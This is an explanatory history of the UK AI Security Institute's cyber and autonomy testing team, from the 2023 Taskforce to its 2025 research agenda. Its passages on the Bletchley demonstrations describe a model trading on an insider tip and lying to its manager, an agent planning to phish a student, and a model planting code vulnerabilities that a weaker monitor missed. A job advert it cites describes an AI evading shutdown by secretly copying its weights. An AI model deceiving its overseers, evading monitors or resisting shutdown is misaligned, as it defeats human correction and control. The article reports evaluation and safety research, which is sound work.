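# The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team of the UK AI Security Institute and its origins in the Frontier AI Taskforce

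## The Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 and its first work on cyber risk

The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team (CAST) is a group of engineers and researchers in the British government who test how well AI models can hack into computer systems, work without supervision and do AI research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing job advert for the team, the tests are meant to give the UK government and its partners an accurate view of what the models can do and how risky they are. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). CAST also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority for cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

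The work began before the team existed, under the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in March 2023, funded in April and turned into the institute that November. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) defines "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model can drop out of the category as newer models surpass it.

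An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The two kinds of harm that matter most for CAST's history are misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use a model as a tool. Evaluators who study it try to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. One ability that could lead to it is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new computers and keeps running without human help.

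Evaluators now use two kinds of test to measure hacking skill. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained puzzle in which the model must break into a target and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out an attack with many steps across several machines. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a 2026 account of tests on a model from the American company Anthropic, includes a range with 32 steps that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The Taskforce's cyber work was much simpler.

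### From adoption to safety

The Taskforce began as an effort to build and adopt AI rather than to test it. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce" in the government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on massive data sets and usable for many tasks. The money was to fund infrastructure for these models and buy them for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption across the economy. Donelan promised that the Taskforce would put safety and reliability first so that the public and businesses would trust the technology enough to adopt it, but nobody quoted in the release mentioned cyber-attacks.

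Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June. He was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers shifted the Taskforce's emphasis by making safety research a key focus for the months before a global AI safety summit, which Britain was to host that autumn. AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Because Hogarth invested in AI, he agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including divesting his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

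On 7 September the government changed the Taskforce's name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament in the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the Taskforce's role in evaluating systems that could pose significant risks to "public safety and global security". The government was already using the language of security some 17 months before the institute added the word to its name. The Taskforce also kept its older mission, at least on paper. In the same statement, ministers still expected its researchers and civil servants to strengthen British AI capability and put frontier models to use in the public sector.

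The Taskforce's formal position was fairly ordinary, though Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government and the June announcement had promised it the "agility and delegated authority" of the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. In its first progress report, published on the day of the renaming, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as functionally a part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, the department's ministers answered to Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Unusually, the chair reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State at DSIT. The director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from the Prime Minister's private office.

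### The case for testing, and who was in the room

The Taskforce's first progress report contains the earliest clear statement of why it should work on hacking. Hogarth argued that AI systems could increase cybersecurity threats as they approach human ability at writing software, and could increase biological threats as they get better at modelling biology. The cyber risk doesn't depend on a company setting out to build a hacking tool, because a model that writes and understands code well has much of what an attacker needs. The report therefore made the case for technical evaluations developed by a neutral third party, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

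The second half of that argument had a weakness, because a neutral examiner needs access to the models and the companies controlled it. They had promised access in June, but in its second progress report, at the end of October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) still described itself as working with them "to secure" it. By then Hogarth wanted independent assessment both before and after a model's release, but all of this depended on voluntary commitments.

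National security officials were involved from the start. Of the seven people whom the Frontier AI Taskforce named to its advisory board in September, three came from that world:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ
- Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security
- Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

The advisory board also included two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and, as vice-chair, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit. Hogarth's reason for the security appointments was that a number of the risks touched on national security. Keast-Butler's seat also gave the Taskforce a link at the most senior level to GCHQ, the agency that contains the NCSC, but it is harder to tell whether the link extended to more junior staff.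 Hogarth did not mention the NCSC in either progress report, and a seat on an advisory board is no evidence that GCHQ staff helped to design or run any test.

### Two strands of outside work

The Taskforce had few researchers of its own, so it bought or borrowed much of its expertise. Two of these arrangements matter for CAST because they covered cyber and autonomous systems.

The Taskforce's cyber work was a partnership with Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity research and consulting firm. Hogarth announced it in September as a "deep collaboration" on risks at the intersection of cybersecurity and frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf was to lead the work. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems and had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model.

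The Taskforce worked on autonomy with ARC Evals, a non-profit that assessed catastrophic risks from frontier models and was later renamed METR. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation. The Taskforce wanted it to look at risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. In October Hogarth added Apollo Research, which specialised in deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The Taskforce worked with Apollo to try to understand the potential loss of human control over AI systems.

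A third contract was related to the cyber work but not part of it. The Taskforce engaged the British company Faculty to measure how much language models could help a novice with bad intentions, as IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported in October. According to the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2023), the contract was worth £487,325 and ran from 5 September to 3 November, the day after the summit closed. DSIT awarded it directly, saying that Faculty had a "unique capability". The dates suggest that at least this part of the research was scheduled around the summit.

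By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partners. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join and had three years of experience. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and at the end of October it had 150, according to the second progress report. Hogarth wrote that recruitment was the hardest part because the government could not match what companies paid.

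Neither report gives a headcount, so the group's size can only be estimated from its researchers' combined years of experience. In February 2024 the Taskforce, which had by then become the AI Safety Institute, had two dozen researchers with more than 165 years of experience between them, or about seven years each (AI Safety Institute, 2024). At that average, 150 years would mean about 22 people. A group of that size had little room for specialist teams.

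### What the Taskforce showed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations for the first day on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute published summaries of much of the material in February 2024, and warned that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust evaluation research.

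The cyber study appears there under misuse. Experts at Trail of Bits broke a cyber-attack down into stages, and each stage into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or smuggling data out of a network. They then scored a language model's performance on each task against that of experts. They concluded that the models then publicly available might make a novice more capable or faster at "a limited number of tasks".

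The finding is modest, and the method could not have supported a stronger one. The scores rested on the judgement of cyber experts, who inferred uplift from how well the model did. Nobody measured uplift directly, because no group of novices attempted the same tasks without a model. The one example in the summary is also a strange choice for a study of cyber-attacks, because it does not involve breaking into a computer. The model wrote a convincing fake persona for a simulated social network, and someone could copy that persona thousands of times to spread disinformation.

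Still, later evidence fits the cautious conclusion. In 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote that the best models available two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

It is reasonable to infer, but not certain, that the audience at Bletchley saw the Trail of Bits results as the cyber part of the misuse session. The institute lists the study in its section on the summit demonstrations, but describes it as research done "in advance of the Summit". In the introduction to that section, it mentions only summaries of two demos, on societal impacts and autonomous systems.

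Other research on misuse had mixed results. Language models and web search often gave users much the same information, though a model could also coach a user through a problem, which a search engine cannot. But the models were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. Working with Faculty, the researchers also found that basic prompting got past the models' built-in safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated methods took only a couple of hours.

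METR contributed a test to the session on loss of control that would have fit equally well under cyber. Its researchers gave an AI agent, a model set up to plan and act with tools such as a web browser, one instruction: steal the login details of a university student, who had volunteered. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from or building a fake university website. The institute concluded that agents of the time could produce and begin a plan on their own, but regularly got stuck.

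Apollo's demonstration was about motives more than skill. The researchers put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about having had the information when its manager asked. The institute added that a single simulated example could not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use. In a third experiment, by the non-profit Redwood Research, a weaker model checking code missed about half of the vulnerabilities that a stronger model had deliberately planted in it.

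METR's phishing test came under loss of control, although phishing is among the most common forms of cybercrime. It examined whether the agent could manage the whole job alone. That ability is a misuse risk if a criminal gives the instruction and a control risk if the system acts against its operators' wishes, so a test of one is often a test of the other. The institute did not draw that conclusion in its summary, and at the time it planned its work on cyber misuse and on autonomous systems under separate headings.

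### Whether the Taskforce had a cyber team

Hogarth named no cyber team in either progress report. The only person he named as leading cyber work was Khlaaf, whom he listed in the September report under the partnership with Trail of Bits rather than among the Taskforce's recruits. The Taskforce's research director, Yarin Gal of Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who helped plan the research, both had backgrounds in machine learning.

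Other records from 2023 bear on the question but do not settle it. BusinessCloud reported in September that Gal and Krueger would build a team to investigate frontier risks "such as cyber-attacks", which suggests a single research team with cyber as one of its subjects. A procurement notice of 6 October, DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), shows that the department was paying for a study of how AI hacking tools might spread around the world, but the notice lists the buyer as DSIT, and the Taskforce was only one part of DSIT. The two posts advertised with the second progress report are better evidence. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes them as a senior research engineer who knew how to train and evaluate models and a senior software engineer. By its account, neither post required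 experience in hacking.

The Taskforce probably worked on cyber risk without a separate cyber team. It supplied partnerships, the first findings and some of the people for the AI Security Institute's later work. One of them was Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was later listed as the institute's chief technology officer. The institute dates its tracking of AI cyber capabilities to 2023 and describes the earliest stage as "chat-based probing", which a small general research group could do with outside help. Separate teams came later. In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute was advertising for someone to "build and lead a team" on loss of control.

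## The two teams of the AI Safety Institute, 2024

Ministers made the Taskforce permanent at the Bletchley summit by turning it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defines its mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

The Taskforce's research team became the core of AISI, Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board now advised the institute. Ministers promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. AISI did not inherit the Taskforce's original mission of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability. That work stayed with DSIT's policy staff, so the people who tested models were no longer responsible, even on paper, for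 getting them adopted.

The companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their models, but this did not carry over automatically to AISI, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. The summit helped somewhat. According to Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine leading AI companies made a voluntary agreement there to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

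DSIT gave AISI three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. AISI was not a regulator. It had no powers over the companies, including any say in whether they released a model, and it would not declare any model "safe". Like the Taskforce, AISI was part of DSIT, and it called itself a directorate of the department in a July 2024 privacy notice (AISI, 2024).

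In arguing for a state tester, DSIT went further than Hogarth, who had complained about companies marking their own homework. It said that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The argument applies better to cyber-attacks than to most other risks, since GCHQ has sensitive knowledge that universities lack.

The founding document also put "both AI safety and security" in scope, more than a year before the institute changed its name. But DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, so testing whether a model could help a hacker counted as safety work.

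### Two posts, two teams

In January 2024, *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* advertised for people to build the institute's research teams. The Cyber Misuse Evaluations Lead was to test the cyber capabilities of frontier models with methods such as threat modelling (working out who might attack, by what route, and where a model could help them) and cyber ranges. The work included studying how much models help novices, which the Taskforce's partner Trail of Bits had only been able to estimate.

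The Loss of Control Evaluations Lead was to build another team, for capabilities that are "precursors to extreme harms". The advert named two that mattered most at the time: autonomous replication and adaptation, and uncontrolled self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the process. A third lead would study safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Research engineers would work inside all the teams, and a shared platform team would build their software, so the split between cyber and loss of control was never complete.

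These adverts described plans, and the cyber team took a while to form. On 5 February Hogarth still listed the cyber lead role as vacant. AISI had 23 technical researchers by then, fewer than six for each of four areas of testing if spread evenly, and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

AISI continued to buy in outside expertise, as the Taskforce had done. According to Contracts Finder (2024), DSIT hired Pattern Labs without a competition from 1 February to 25 April for "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work". The department later extended the contract and raised its value from £195,434 to £293,151. Contractors therefore probably did some of the institute's early cyber testing, although the notice does not mention any particular test.

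### The four areas of testing

Hogarth's report of 5 February sets out four areas, each with its own question:

- **Misuse:** how far does a model lower the barriers for a person who wants to cause harm in the real world? AISI looked at two kinds of misuse, chemical and biological capabilities and "cyber offense".
- **Societal impacts:** how do models affect the people who use them and society at large, and what do people use them for?
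- **Autonomous systems:** what can a system do when it acts semi-autonomously in the real world? This covered copying itself, deceiving people and creating more powerful AI models.
- **Safeguards:** how well do a model's protections hold up against people who try to get around them?

The January post on loss of control evidently belonged to "autonomous systems", since both descriptions include self-replication and AI that builds better AI.

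AISI did not explain why it kept cyber and autonomy apart, but the questions suggest a reason. A tester who studies misuse has to consider the user, because coaching a novice is worrying only if the novice would have failed with a search engine. Loss of control involves no such user, so the tester asks whether the system could carry out a whole chain of actions by itself, including actions nobody asked for.

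The two questions also called for different methods. In a description of its approach four days later, the AI Safety Institute listed "human uplift evaluations" and "AI agent evaluations" as separate techniques. It also used automated question sets and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests.

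The boundary was slightly less clear than the four headings suggest. In an advert for research scientists with an August 2024 deadline, AISI listed five "workstreams" because it had split misuse in two. Cyber misuse and autonomous systems were still separate, but the autonomous systems workstream included "trajectories that start from a misuse event". The autonomy researchers would therefore cover a system that copied itself from machine to machine, even if a criminal had released it.

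### The first published results

AISI (2024) published its first test results on 20 May, in the week of the second global AI summit, in Seoul. It had tested five language models already in public use, and named them after colours to hide which company had made each one.

For the cyber tests, AISI set 105 capture-the-flag tasks. It gave each model a "scaffold", software that let the model run Python code, type commands into a computer and edit files. The model had three attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. The agent tests used a similar scaffold for general computer work, mostly software engineering. AISI graded these tasks by how long a human expert would need, from short ones such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine to long ones such as building a web app. The post gives no total for the agent tasks.

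| Tasks | Number | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Public hacking tasks for high-school students | 83 | The most capable models solved more than half |
| Public hacking tasks for university students | 12 | Models sometimes worked out what a program file did, but made no headway on other kinds of problem |
| Private hacking tasks written by experts | 10 | Scores comparable to those on the public tasks |
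| Agent tasks of under an hour | Not stated | Two models completed 20–40%, a third under 10% |
| Agent tasks of over four and up to 20 hours | Not stated | No model completed any |

Breaking weak encryption was the hardest kind of hacking task. On short agent tasks, the models often failed because of small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they started with good plans but didn't test their work or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes treated unfinished steps as complete.

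Hacking looked less dangerous than other areas in the same exercise. Most of the models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as experts with PhD-level training. When AISI used simple attacks on safeguards, the models it tested complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five tries.

The cyber results had limits, several of which AISI pointed out. The public tasks were teaching exercises, which may not cover the skills that matter in a real attack, and the models might have seen the solutions in training. AISI wrote the ten private tasks to check for this second problem. Scores on the two sets were similar, which suggests that memory did not explain the results, but ten tasks are a small sample.

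The results were also only a lower bound on the models' abilities, because a better scaffold might have got more out of them. AISI's own scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, a public test of AI assistants, when the best scored 32%. The post reports no results from a cyber range and no measurement of uplift to novice hackers, although the January advert had singled out both. AISI was running controlled trials of human uplift by then, but it mentioned them only under chemistry and biology.

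AISI classed its cyber test as a misuse test, but no person took part. The model got a target and some tools and worked alone, as it did in the agent tests. The institute therefore separated the two risks in its organisation but, at least in its published work, tested them in much the same way. This overlap is more important for the later history of the two teams.

The scores are long out of date as a guide to what AI can do. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported "significant improvement" on cyber ranges.

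### Testing before release

All five models were already on the market, so the May results came too late to influence their release. Pre-deployment testing was meant to be AISI's main contribution, and Hogarth had reported in February that this testing had begun. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published with the May results, he mentioned one frontier model that the institute had tested before its release, spoke of "real engagement" from the companies, and put the technical staff at over 30.

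The Ada Lovelace Institute, an outside research group, was less impressed. In *Safety first?* (2024), published three days earlier, it cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had asked for. Even companies that cooperated usually let testers prompt the model but not see its training data. The group wanted Parliament to give AISI legal powers to demand access and block releases.

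MPs responded to the same reports in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), calling the access problem "if accurate, a major concern". In an accompanying notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

Hogarth's account does not contradict the critics, because one model could have been tested before release even if most developers withheld theirs. Access seems to have improved later in the year. In November, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. They did not say how many of these evaluations took place before release, but soon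 afterwards AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

Ilott and Leung also wrote that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), a summary of a later Ada Lovelace Institute report.

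### Cyber skills as a common bottleneck

By the time of the May results, Hogarth expected agents to be the next big change. Until then, most of the worry had been that a model would give a criminal useful information, whereas an agent could carry out the crime itself. In the fourth progress report, he wrote that the evaluations teams were building tasks to track whether AI could help with a crime from beginning to end, and gave cybercrime as an example. AISI also planned longer and more realistic cyber tests, which it was working on with the government's national security experts.

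The autonomy researchers were moving towards the same ground from the other side. AISI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024), a June advert for the Autonomous Systems team, lists four groups within it:

- one to build AI agents better than any publicly available, for the use of the other research teams
- one on uncontrolled self-improvement
- one on autonomous replication
- one on manipulation and deception

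The advert's example of a threat is an AI that avoids shutdown by secretly copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to other hardware and starting a copy there. Taking data out of a guarded network without permission is a form of hacking, and Trail of Bits had listed it in 2023 as a stage of a cyber-attack.

The teams also came to share a test format. In October, AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it used capture-the-flag tasks extensively in its agent evaluations, because they could be scored automatically and suited many skills and levels of difficulty. It still listed cyber offence under misuse and autonomous systems as a separate area.

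AISI's *Research Engineer* (2025), a job advert of 9 January 2025 for the "Cyber Misuse Team", describes the team's work about five weeks before the institute changed its name. The team was building difficult cyber tasks for AI agents, along with government-run infrastructure to track their progress. A new engineer might also measure how much AI helps attackers, or do research on preventing misuse and defending against AI-enabled attacks. The selection criteria included knowledge of frontier models, but experience in cyber security was only "nice-to-have".

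In the same advert, AISI gave a second reason for the work besides the threat from hackers, which was that cyber capabilities form "common bottlenecks" in other areas of risk, including chemical and biological harm and autonomous systems. Bottlenecks here are steps that a dangerous plan can't do without. For example, an AI system trying to copy itself may have to break into a computer first, and if it can't, its other abilities matter much less. The Autonomous Systems team therefore needed to know how well models could hack before it could judge its own main threat, but in January 2025 AISI was still recruiting for a separate cyber team.

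## The renaming to AI Security Institute in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the new Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming AISI the AI Security Institute. His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

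The most concrete change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. The department also said AISI would partner with the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research partnership. In the same release it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, but AISI tested Anthropic's models.

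### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and in the same sentence promised a "renewed focus". Hogarth, still the chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. In a video report by Brooksl for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", which implied that the old name had been misleading. Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

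Journalists disagreed about whether the announcement narrowed or broadened AISI's work. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI was no longer watching societal risks and no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok". MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role", with fraud and child abuse material added to its work on more existential risks.

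Both articles first appeared at 00:01 London time, before Kyle had spoken. The press release does not mention loss of control, so Meyer's reading was reasonable at the time. Kyle contradicted it in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that AISI's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic".

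Kyle (2025) repeated this concern in a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also told Onwurah that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed", meaning whether or not anyone can download their weights.

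The instruction was only partly new, because the AI Safety Institute had said a year earlier that it would consider openly released systems. But Kyle told ITN that AISI was "now starting to test models from around the world", which suggests a change in practice. In Munich he added that the government could not discuss the test results publicly and would share them with allies.

A minister's letter is good evidence that loss of control stayed within the institute's remit, but it gives little indication of how many people worked on the problem or how much money they had.

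Meyer was right about bias, and Kyle's "always" leaves out the institute's early work on it. When Rishi Sunak set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AISI did some of that work, and in February 2024 it published an experiment in which researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent.

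But AISI had started to move away from bias before Kyle did, so he probably made official a change that was already well under way. AISI planned to follow the career study with work focused on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. When it described its research on societal impacts in October 2024, it mentioned manipulation, unsafe advice, criminal misuse and social destabilisation, but not bias.

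The exclusion of freedom of speech is odder, because it was not among AISI's testing priorities in either February or October 2024, so ruling it out removed nothing visible from the work. The exclusion may have been aimed at an audience in Washington. About three days before the renaming, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance spoke dismissively of AI safety. Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration, and *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, November 2025) took much the same view. Kyle's explanation for the refusal was that the Paris text had not dealt with national security. The timing fits the critics' account, but no published document establishes the motive.

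### The objections

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias out of AISI's scope, according to Mark Say's article *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty, but argued that bias and discrimination were well-established harms, that somebody still had to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and that the government had previously promised to tackle such risks through AISI. The Independent reported that he also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

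Birtwistle asked who would now do this work. Kyle replied in his letter that DSIT was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He did not say that either would test frontier models, so his reply did not answer this part of the objection.

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that AISI would now look only at harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. An AI system that malfunctions in a power grid or a financial market could do enormous damage with no criminal involved. That is a good argument against a remit limited to misuse, but Kyle's speech the same day made clear that he had not limited AISI's remit in that way.

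The third objection came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which attributed its statement to its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. She had led the Taskforce's partnership with Trail of Bits in 2023 and, according to her institute biography, led cyber evaluations for AISI's launch while she was an engineering director at the firm.

Khlaaf (2025) feared that AISI would do security badly, not that it would pay security too much attention. She took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. She warned that such models have cyber vulnerabilities, that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them, and that they might be cleared for use too early after "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny". She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

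The Anthropic deal in the same press release lends some support to that last demand. Her reading of the defence partnership is more speculative. Kyle described the partnership's purpose as assessing "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge that can be used for both ordinary research and weapons. AISI had also never offered to certify any system as safe.

MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quoted Brad Carson of the American group ARI, who said that the institute's name could change as long as its work continued. Bhatti, writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, argued that AISI was already too focused on narrow risks and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use AI.

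### The lists of 2024 and 2025

AISI's new research plans provide a better test of these claims. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates their release to 6 May 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, as well as research on better testing and on "solutions". The table compares this agenda with the four areas AISI published in February 2024.

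| February 2024 | May 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyber offence | Cyber misuse | New name, same subject, much more detail |
| Misuse: chemical and biological | Dual-use science | New name; AISI withheld the details |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience; human influence | Split in two; no work on bias listed; jobs and critical infrastructure added |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems | Same name; more on evading human control; building better AI no longer listed |
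| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Moved from the risks to the "solutions" |
| Not listed | Criminal misuse | Added as a separate area |
| Not listed | Control; alignment | Added under "solutions" |

Some of the changes look bigger than they were because the 2024 list covered only what AISI would test before a model's release, whereas the agenda covers its whole research programme. Control and alignment appear only in the agenda, but AISI had planned research beyond testing since it was founded.

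Even so, the agenda is strong evidence that AISI had not given up on the problem of runaway AI. Its control researchers were studying how to restrict and monitor AI systems that might work against their developers. Its alignment researchers, who look for ways to stop systems from attempting harm at all, began with the honesty of AI as it advances "past AGI to superintelligence", meaning from human-level ability to well beyond it.

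AISI also continued to work on societal risks. Its work on societal resilience, which it called a new activity for 2025, covered over-reliance on AI, unstable markets, threats to employment and the risks of building AI into critical infrastructure. This partly answers Birtwistle's complaint about jobs and the Center for AI Policy's complaint about malfunctions. Its work on human influence covered manipulation and the emotional bonds people form with chatbots.

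In 2024, the work on autonomous systems included AI that creates more capable AI, but the 2025 agenda does not list this among CAST's aims. AISI may simply have left it out, since it said it could not publish the full scope of its research. In a later list of research areas, AISI again asked how well AI systems can conduct AI research.

### The criminal misuse team

The criminal misuse team was not as new as the press release implied. AISI had reported in October 2024 that its societal impacts team was already considering how AI could enable crime. *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist*, a 2025 AISI job advert, lists the new team's leader as Christopher Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who had run the societal impacts work since early 2024. The team therefore seems to have grown out of the part of AISI that critics thought Kyle had shut down. The advert also lists "the possibility of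 loss of control" among the institute's main concerns.

Its first published method tested whether models would refuse to help with crime. AISI and its government partners wrote requests for technical assistance, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting the auditors. Some were explicitly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded the requests to make a large set, put them to a variety of models, and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged in the agenda that the test covered only text and single requests, and measured only compliance. A model could therefore do badly on it by giving advice that was of little use to a criminal.

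AISI planned to fix this by comparing the models' help with what people could achieve with an internet search, and by testing audio, images and video. The February announcement had emphasised the problem of child abuse images, but in May AISI still called this an "emerging area" it was exploring.

By July the institute was advertising for a criminal misuse workstream lead, which UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) presented as a move against cybercrime. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the criminal misuse team's broader work on impersonation scams, faked audio and video, and anonymised records of AI use, which can reveal attempts at misuse. The cyber misuse team remained interested in "profitable cybercrime", so the two teams' subjects overlapped.

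### Cyber misuse in the 2025 agenda

Working with the NCSC, LASR and other government experts, the cyber team first aimed to identify scenarios in which AI-driven hacking could do significant harm, for example to critical national infrastructure. The researchers then worked out which abilities a model would need for each scenario and how much expertise a person would need to draw those abilities out. They also built frameworks for turning test scores into estimates of real risk. This addressed a weakness of the May 2024 results, which were based mostly on teaching exercises.

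By May 2025 the team had built more than 80 automated evaluations, which covered finding vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence on a target, and developing tools and malware. The hardest tasks required roughly the skill of a cyber security expert. The figure isn't comparable with the 105 tasks of a year earlier, because AISI did not say how many tasks each evaluation contained.

Automated tests are quick enough to run in the short time before a model's release, but the team found that they often missed the limit of what a model could do. AISI therefore used "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and in AI worked on a model together. They looked for the least human help an AI agent needed to finish a task, and explored its abilities in a more open-ended way. The institute thought this better represented a sophisticated attacker, who would not give up after a few failed attempts.

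Two of the team's earliest plans, cyber ranges and studies of novices, were still listed as future research 16 months after the January 2024 job advert mentioned them. The ranges were to simulate company networks and operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. AISI published range results in 2026. To measure uplift directly, the team expected to give less skilled people various cyber tasks, with some people having access to AI models and others only the internet. The researchers also wanted to check the difficulty of their tasks against human performance and to study how agents failed.

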